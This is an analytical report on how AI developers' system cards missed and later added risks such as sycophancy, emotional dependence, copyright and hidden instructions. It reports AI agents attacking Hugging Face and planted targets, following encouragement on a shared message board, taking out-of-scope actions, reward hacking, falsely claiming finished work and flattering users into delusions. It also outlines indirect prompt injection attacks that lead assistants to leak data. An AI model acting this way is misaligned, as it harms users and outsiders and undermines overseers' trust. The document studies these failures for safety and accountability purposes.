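The warning about interactions between systems also came true. The message board is a clear example of a harmful loop between AI systems, in which one agent's discovery gave the others something to build on and their results drew in more agents. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

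The card's sections on autonomy and tools contain no warning that safety tests could harm outsiders. That risk was much smaller in 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues had a person watch each agent and step in if necessary. By July 2026, OpenAI was running far more agents than people could watch. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, nine days after they first broke in and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

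## Harms the documents barely mentioned: usage logs and lawsuits

Some of the most serious harms that people now attribute to chatbots began with ordinary use, such as a teenager asking for help with homework. The 2023 documents barely cover months-long conversations or users growing attached to a chatbot. The GPT-4 card also leaves out two unrelated risks, copyright claims and hidden instructions in web pages.

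### What the documents offered on vulnerable users

Three passages in the GPT-4 card come closest to covering these harms. In a footnote about the model's biases, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy can worsen with scale, and cited a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. It also listed advice or encouragement for self-harm as harmful content, and included an example in which GPT-4-launch declined a request about self-injury and suggested that the user talk to a professional or someone they trusted. In the section on overreliance, OpenAI asked developers to consider how changes to a model's style, tone or "perceived personality" might affect users.

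Anthropic advised against using AI assistants where mental health is involved. But in the same announcement, it invited people to think of Claude as a "friendly, enthusiastic colleague or personal assistant", which could encourage them to talk to Claude about their troubles, as they would with a friendly colleague.

These statements do not predict harm from long conversations in which a user grows attached to the chatbot. OpenAI treated self-harm as a problem of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, but a long conversation may contain no such request. A user can move from schoolwork to philosophy to loneliness over several weeks, and each answer can be kind and within the rules. Any harm builds up gradually, as the user comes to prefer the chatbot to other people or grows surer of a false belief because every reply agrees with it. Anthropic's advice has a similar gap, because a conversation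 can turn to mental health without the user deciding to seek help.

Public signs of the problem had already appeared. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a two-hour conversation in which Bing's chatbot, then running an early version of GPT-4, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded that long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited conversations to five turns. The same month, Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of the risk to emotionally vulnerable people.

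### A trial and three million conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. For the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

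People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and compulsive use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start but did not randomly assign the time they spent, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use.

The randomised comparisons gave less alarming results. For the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, though the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

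On average, the participants were about 40 years old and used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The trial is therefore weak evidence about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

The second study could look for such people in OpenAI's own records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support. No human read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

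Most of the ChatGPT conversations that Phang and colleagues analysed were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than other users to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. An average over all users would hide this small group almost completely. The analysis covered only conversations in English, and people chose whether to answer the survey.

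### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Training rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

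Suppose a flattering answer scores d points lower than an honest one on the main signal but g points higher with users. If the signals have weights w₁ and w₂, training favours flattery when

w₂g > w₁d.

When d is 0.3 and g is 0.5, weights of 0.8 on d and 0.2 on g favour the honest answer, by 0.24 to 0.10. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 favours flattery, by 0.20 to 0.18. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if each signal is useful by itself.

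OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who were given the update seemed to like it. But users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the ratings and released the update. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company was aware of the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

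Sycophancy narrowly counts as "understated" rather than "missing", because readers could have acted on the 2023 footnote. It cited Perez and colleagues, who had published tests for the behaviour that readers could have run. But OpenAI gave them no reason to do so, because it didn't mention that agreeing with users could harm those users.

OpenAI's advice about "perceived personality" has proved more relevant. It was meant for other companies, but it describes OpenAI's own mistake in April 2025. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

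### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress or attachment in their conversations. The last column of the table converts these percentages to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. The same person may appear in more than one row.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
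|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. If a classifier caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, a true rate of 0.05% would appear as about 0.15%. The classifiers also miss people who are in distress but never mention it.

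The verdict on emotional dependence is "missing". The GPT-4 card uses the word "dependency" to describe people who stop checking answers or lose skills, but it does not warn that someone might come to depend on the chatbot for company. The number of people affected is uncertain, but OpenAI's researchers have found emotionally dependent users in the trial and the logs.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later cases

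Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company responded in November 2025 by denying that it caused his death, citing his "misuse" of the product, and saying he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI designed it to work.

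According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both figures are right, a test that checked whether individual answers recommended help could have given ChatGPT a good score in the months before he died.

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California courts in November 2025, four of them over deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* also lists cases in which someone other than the user was harmed. In one, a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. In another, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

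In 2026, a mother sued over her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*), and a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Two of three suits filed that October concern people who say that months of conversation led to psychosis.

The harm alleged in the third October suit developed gradually. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias had used ChatGPT for almost three years for subjects such as homework and hiking routes. In January 2026, he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His family alleges that over the next three months the conversation moved to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They also allege that 23 days before his death he asked directly about ending his life,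 and that OpenAI alerted nobody.

Nearly all of this comes from the plaintiffs' side. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) opens with the same words as the press release by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), so it adds little independent support.

Courts have so far dealt more with legal categories than with what caused the harm. In suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot count as a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November 2026 OpenAI again asked the federal court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

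Another federal judge in Florida had taken a different view in May 2025, when she allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused his death.

### Why logs and lawsuits don't establish the cause

OpenAI's estimates count ChatGPT users in distress, including those whose distress has nothing to do with ChatGPT. A 2023 American government survey found that 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If people spend five or six weeks planning on average, about 0.15% of adults would be doing so in any given week, the same share that OpenAI reported among its users. The match is partly luck, since the duration is a guess and many people would not tell a chatbot about their plans. Still,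 the calculation shows that OpenAI's figure could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on users' distress.

Lawsuits have a similar problem. The World Health Organization's figures imply about nine suicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it about their plans, and their families would have painful chat logs to read.

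The same arithmetic shows why OpenAI can't treat a small number of lawsuits as evidence that ChatGPT is safe. If ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by only 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, and nobody could identify them from individual histories. ChatGPT might also lower the risk. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and may help prevent suicide.

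Chat logs are much better evidence of what a model wrote than of the effect it had. A full transcript can prove that a safeguard failed, but plaintiffs choose which passages to publish. OpenAI says the Raines' selection lacks context, and the logs it submitted in reply are sealed. A verdict would settle whether the company was liable for a particular death under that court's rules, which is a narrower question than whether chatbots increase suicide.

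For now, the claim that ChatGPT has caused suicides is "not testable" with public evidence, but OpenAI could produce better evidence from data it already collects. When it tests an update on only some users, or introduces a safeguard in stages, it can choose the groups at random and compare how many people in each later show signs of distress. Severe outcomes are rare, so the groups would need to be very large, but few organisations have as many users to study.

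### Copyright

The GPT-4 card does not mention copyright. OpenAI disclosed that the model had learned from "licensed, created, and publicly available" data. In its discussion of the economy, it wrote that access to training data could change who holds power in an industry, but not that the data's owners might object. Programmers had already sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub in November 2022 over a coding model trained on public code.

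All three developers have since faced claims from writers or publishers. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and submitted 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get them. A judge let the main claims proceed in 2025. That November, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models, including GPT-4, had memorised German song lyrics and ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling.

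In June 2025, two judges in California ruled on whether training on books without permission was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. The other judge ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that such training would be illegal in many other circumstances.

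The verdict for OpenAI's card is "missing" because a reader would not have expected any dispute, let alone a settlement of this size. American judges have so far been more critical of how developers obtained books than of training itself.

### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page, email or file and wait for a model to read them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

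Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot. They used text that was invisible to anyone viewing the web page but led the chatbot to try to get personal information from the user.

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI came close to discussing hidden instructions when it warned about adversarial system messages, which are instructions written to make the model misbehave. But those messages come from the person who controls the model. When a stranger writes hidden instructions, the user is the victim, so warning or banning the user does no good.

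The danger grew as companies connected models to private data. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's office assistant send out a company's internal information, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The verdict is "missing" because the weakness was publicly known before GPT-4's release and later appeared in widely used products. There is less evidence of actual damage than for copyright, since the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations.

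### Why the documents left these risks out

The best-supported explanation for the gap on long conversations is that OpenAI mostly tested short ones. Its automatic tests measured how often a prompt produced forbidden content, and most examples in the GPT-4 system card show one request and one reply. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Even without that decline, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to each message has a 63% chance of giving at least one in a conversation of 1,000 messages.

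A change in testing also helped bring this risk to light. In 2024, 65 of OpenAI's red teamers held spoken conversations of several turns with GPT-4o through its phone app. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* reports that the resulting card warned of emotional reliance and noted that some early users seemed to be forming connections with the model. Longer tests may not be enough by themselves. Some of Meta's prompts for Llama 2 were also several turns long, but a hostile exchange of that length is very different from three months of friendly conversations.

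There is also evidence that OpenAI planned for the wrong kind of user. In 2025, it wrote that the safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, and that people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had even a year earlier. The increase is plausible, and OpenAI could check it in its usage logs, but it gave no figures.

The choice of red teamers is a weaker explanation. Although OpenAI's recruiting favoured familiar risks, its panel included people from healthcare and from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. Adding a few psychologists or former Replika users might have changed the system card, but that is conjecture.

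Product scope explains some omissions better than others. OpenAI left images and fine-tuning out of the card, but these have little to do with attachment. Voice conversations and ChatGPT's memory of past chats matter more, but OpenAI added both only after publishing the card. There is direct evidence that scope explains the omission of hidden instructions. Nine days after launching GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, and said that its red teamers had found ways to use them for prompt injection. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem but treated it as a risk of the new product.

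No public evidence shows that legal caution led OpenAI to say little about copyright in the GPT-4 system card. It is the obvious suspicion, because plaintiffs could quote a company that listed infringement among its model's risks. OpenAI said at the time that it was withholding details of GPT-4's training data for competitive and safety reasons. It also wrote openly about privacy, which carries legal risks too. Early drafts of the card might settle the question, but a company can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

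## How later system cards changed their lists of risks

OpenAI left image input out of the GPT-4 card and covered it six months later, in the GPT-4V card of September 2023. That card describes risks specific to models with vision, such as identifying strangers from photographs, working out where a picture was taken and misreading medical scans. OpenAI learned about some of these risks from a trial with Be My Eyes, a service that helps blind people with visual tasks. Some users wanted descriptions of the faces of people they met, but a model that can describe faces might also let anyone identify a stranger.

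Developers added many risks to later system cards because new abilities had created them. They added others because of policies they had written in advance, and a few after public failures. When a developer adds a risk after an incident, it concedes that its earlier list was incomplete.

### From a list of harms to thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, introduced a scorecard for four of the most dangerous abilities: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical". With the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI published its rule that it would release a model only if every score was medium or below once safeguards were in place. The GPT-4 card did not tie its warnings to any such rule.

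The revision of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains how a risk gets onto the list. It has to meet all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
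- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI put four other abilities, including self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests, into "research categories" that it would study but not yet track. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there too, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. It also removed the grades "low" and "medium", which it said had played no practical part in its work.

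The three companies' lists resemble each other partly because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for its five criteria, and that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks but adds that new risks may need safeguards before they cause harm, so its list of thresholds is not meant to be a record of past harms.

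### The changes side by side

The table covers the main documents from September 2023 to October 2026. "Added" marks a risk's first appearance among these documents, so a smaller card published between them may have covered it earlier.

| Document | Added | Dropped, narrowed or given a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Identifying people, locating photographs, errors in medical images | – |
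| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | – | Four risks graded from low to critical |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Imitating voices, identifying speakers, copyrighted content, emotional reliance | Rated on all four tracked risks |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | AI self-improvement as a separate risk | Persuasion dropped, nuclear and radiological weapons no longer tracked |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy, hidden instructions, false reports of completed work | Treated as "High" for biological and chemical weapons |
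| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | Tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests for users under 18, unrequested contact between agents | "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" for biological and chemical weapons |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3, March 2024 | Self-replication, biological and cyber tests under the company's scaling policy | Released at AI Safety Level 2 |
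| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Hidden instructions, reward hacking, child safety | Level 2, with a warning about the next model |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Assessments of alignment and of the model's own welfare | Opus 4 released at Level 3 |
| Claude 5.5 models, September and October 2026 | Political even-handedness, disordered eating, owning up to hidden changes in code | Separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons |
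| **Meta** | | |
| Llama 3 paper, July 2024 | Uplift tests for cyber, chemical and biological attacks | – |
| Llama 4 card, April 2025 | – | Three "critical" areas: weapons, child safety and cyberattacks |

Anthropic's list has grown the most. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has a chapter on reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure. Three months later, the Claude 4 card added a long assessment of whether the model might deceive or work against people, and one of whether the model might have interests that matter morally. The launch announcement for Claude 2 covers neither subject.

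Meta, by contrast, published less documentation for Llama 4 than for Llama 3. The Llama 3 paper describes experiments in which volunteers attempted cyberattacks with and without the model, and exercises in planning chemical and biological attacks. Llama 4 had a much shorter model card and no comparable paper.

### What prompted the changes

A company's explanation is the best public evidence of why it added a risk to its list, though the company may leave out embarrassing reasons. The timing of a change is weaker evidence, because developers usually work on several problems at once and a new test can take months to build. Some changes need neither kind of evidence because they plainly result from a new product feature or a policy.

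In two recent documents, AI companies say that incidents changed how they assess risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that summarises its model reports, says that incidents during cybersecurity testing led the company to raise its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend.

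| Change | What the developer says | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (Claude 3.7, GPT-5) | The models could now use a computer, browse the web or read email | New capability |
| False reports of completed work (GPT-5) | An earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not | Behaviour of an earlier model |
| AI self-improvement (April 2025) | Very fast progress could outrun human oversight | Policy framework |
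| Attacks on planted targets, contact between agents (Astra) | OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face attack | Internal incident |
| Alignment risk raised from "very low" to "low" (August 2026) | Recent incidents made Anthropic less certain | Internal incident |

Both incidents happened while the developers were testing their own models, not in customer use. Real use has changed how developers test more than which risks they list. OpenAI replaced its older tests for forbidden content, which recent models passed almost perfectly, with harder ones modelled on real conversations. For Astra, it also measured factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as wrong.

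OpenAI based one of the new agent tests on the Hugging Face attack. It took some of the hardest problems from the benchmark behind the attack and planted a second, easier flag in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that flag alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In a second test, OpenAI posted messages encouraging bad behaviour to a simulated message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

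These results are encouraging but narrow, as OpenAI acknowledges, because they cover situations similar to one that had already gone wrong. For the same card, the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a different situation, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took out-of-scope action in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Tests based on a past incident can therefore miss much of the risk of future ones. It is unclear how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its behaviour.

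### Sycophancy: a change that OpenAI attributes to deployment

Sycophancy, which the GPT-4 card mentioned in a footnote, has a full section in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The section opens with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025, so there is little doubt that public use prompted the change. When training GPT-5, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal.

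On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. If the graders used for training and testing were similar, part of this improvement may come from the model learning to score well with that kind of grader. OpenAI also measured real conversations during early trials of the new model, and found that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This is better evidence because the original failure occurred in real conversations, but OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the figures don't show how common sycophantic answers still were.

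Anthropic tests for the same behaviour as part of a wider check on honesty. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Sonnet 5.5 improved on its predecessor in all but one. The exception was evasive or overcautious answers about contentious political and social subjects, which the two models were about equally likely to give.

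### Emotional reliance: warned about in 2024, measured in 2025

Tests for emotional reliance came later. OpenAI warned about the risk in the GPT-4o system card after seeing signs of it in early testing with users. The new voice feature had made the problem easier to see.

A year later, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI still described emotional dependency as something it was researching. It called such cases important but hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. The card also reports that Microsoft's testers, who covered "psychosocial harms" such as emotional entanglement, found that GPT-5's reasoning model had room to improve at recognising some users in distress. OpenAI gave no figure for how its models did in this area.

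OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) published the figures in October 2025. OpenAI had made two new sets of difficult conversations and used them to test the August version of ChatGPT's default model and an updated version. The table shows the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules.

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

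The August model had therefore broken the rules in almost three quarters of the difficult mental health conversations, while people were using it every day. Most conversations are much easier than these, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer failures. The improvement may also look larger than it was, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which left a new model plenty of room to improve. Failures on the mental health test fell by about 90%, whereas OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80% overall.

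OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 card on 7 August that it was developing such tests, 19 days before the Raine family sued, so the lawsuit cannot have started this work. It may have made the work more urgent, but there is no public evidence either way, and OpenAI presents the tests in the addendum as the fulfilment of its August promise. There is good evidence in this case that deployment mattered, but the only evidence that litigation did is the timing.

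OpenAI added both subjects to the checks it makes before every release when it released GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.1 card also included early measurements from live use, which can detect changes in people's behavior that a fixed test would miss. For Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and scored every reply instead of only the last one. These simulations are much closer to the months-long conversations in the lawsuits than anything in the GPT-4 card, although a simulated user cannot grow lonelier or more attached in the way a person can.

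### Persuasion: tracked in 2023, dropped in 2025

Persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI tracked in 2023, and CoinGape reported that the company rated GPT-4o borderline medium on it. The GPT-4o system card describes a test that compared the model's political messages with human writers' messages on 12 topics. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive on three topics.

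OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its April 2025 framework, saying that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and citing its definition of severe harm. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would address the rest through rules against political manipulation and campaigning and by investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

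OpenAI's explanation is consistent with its criteria. A campaign that shifts opinion over several months is neither instantaneous nor clearly irreversible, and few people would expect it to kill thousands. The threat reports available at the time also showed that operations reached small audiences, although OpenAI did not give that as its reason. The policy framework is therefore the best-supported cause, and there is no sign that deployment had shown persuasion to be harmless.

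OpenAI may also have dropped persuasion from its ratings to avoid delaying its models. Under the old rules, a "High" rating for persuasion would have blocked a release, and models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI released o3 the day after it published the new framework. Nothing public shows that a "High" rating was near or that it influenced the decision, so this remains a suspicion. Outsiders can no longer check it because the later ratings leave persuasion out.

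Others still treat persuasion as a serious risk. Microsoft included it among the "frontier harms" it tested for in GPT-5, four months after OpenAI's decision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories, including OpenAI, to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The public may see little of these assessments, because the code requires full reports to the EU's AI Office but at most a summary for everyone else.

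Investigations of misuse also won't catch an ordinary assistant with a slight political lean, which Anthropic's test of political even-handedness partly addresses. Its researchers give Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political positions, and another Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% without added instructions, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5. The test measures bias more than influence, because a balanced pair of answers can still be highly persuasive to the two people who read them.

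### Where the broad social risks went

The GPT-4 card also covered jobs, racing between developers, bias and overreliance. OpenAI kept these subjects but moved or narrowed each one.

Discussion of AI's effects on jobs mostly moved from system cards to separate research. In September 2025, OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT and a benchmark that compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. Anthropic has published regular reports on the economic uses of Claude since February 2025. These publications contain far more data than a paragraph in a system card could. However, they don't offer a forecast for a particular model to customers deciding whether to adopt it, and no one has to delay a release because of their findings.

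In 2023, OpenAI used "acceleration" for the risk that companies would hurry one another. The nearest category it tracks now is AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the research that produces its successors. A model would reach "Critical" if, for example, it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Astra scored 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which was still below OpenAI's mark for "High". This category doesn't measure competition between companies, which OpenAI now addresses mainly in a provision that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them. OpenAI says it would still keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

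The fairness section of the GPT-5 card has only one table and a two-sentence comment. The table gives results on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. A model could pass this test and still score identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's group. OpenAI has studied fairness towards ChatGPT's users in a separate paper, but the card covers much less than the 2023 GPT-4 card, which discussed unequal refusals and decisions about people's opportunities.

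OpenAI came to treat overreliance as a problem of accuracy. It reported that GPT-5's fast model made 26% fewer false or partly false claims than GPT-4o, and that the reasoning model made 65% fewer than o3. It also tested whether the model would indicate that it couldn't finish a task. When asked about images that OpenAI had removed from the prompt, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Both improvements should help users, but neither test measured whether users check what they read.

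The test for Astra has a similar gap, because it consists of conversations in which users had already noticed a mistake. Overreliance concerns the mistakes that users miss, which this test leaves out. Suppose users notice and report 90% of invented quotations but only 10% of subtly wrong summaries. If the two errors are equally common, nine of every ten errors in the test will be invented quotations. A developer could then nearly eliminate the errors in the test while leaving almost half of those that occur in actual use.

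### The case for narrower cards

The best argument for thresholds is that they tie a finding to an action. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored every use in which the model had access to tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. The GPT-4 card warned about weapons and cyberattacks but did not specify what result would have stopped the release.

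A short list also lets developers test each risk in more depth. In 2023, OpenAI relied on expert judgement for most of its claims about hacking. For Astra, its own experts gave the model a browser and an operating system kernel to attack, and were not allowed to help with ideas. The model found unknown flaws in both and built a working attack on each. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had protections missing from the version Astra first attacked. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 most realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Claims this specific are much easier to prove wrong than a claim that a model "could lower the cost of certain steps".

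Developers can also use thresholds to match safeguards to the model. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Even so, it restricts biology research more tightly on Claude Opus 5.5 than on the weaker Sonnet 5.5, so fewer scientists lose useful help than if the strictest rules applied to both.

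### The case against them

The five criteria exclude slow harms almost by definition. The harms that earlier sections marked "missing" (product leaks, emotional dependence, copyright and hidden instructions) would each have failed at least one criterion. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for example, is less than 1% of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. OpenAI would have missed the same harms in 2023 if this framework had been its only list of risks.

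A slow harm such as emotional dependence can be as large as a sudden one. If ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide among its 800 million weekly users by 3% above the global rate, it would cause about 2,160 extra deaths a year. Nobody knows whether such an increase exists, but a harm of that size would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe" and could still fall outside the framework because it was neither instantaneous nor irremediable. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also excludes some slow harms, because it counts only harm from a single incident, though its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

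Developers also write, interpret and revise their own thresholds. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They may have been right, but their company wanted to sell the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, welcomes the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misbehaviour by models inside the company, but argues that it isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

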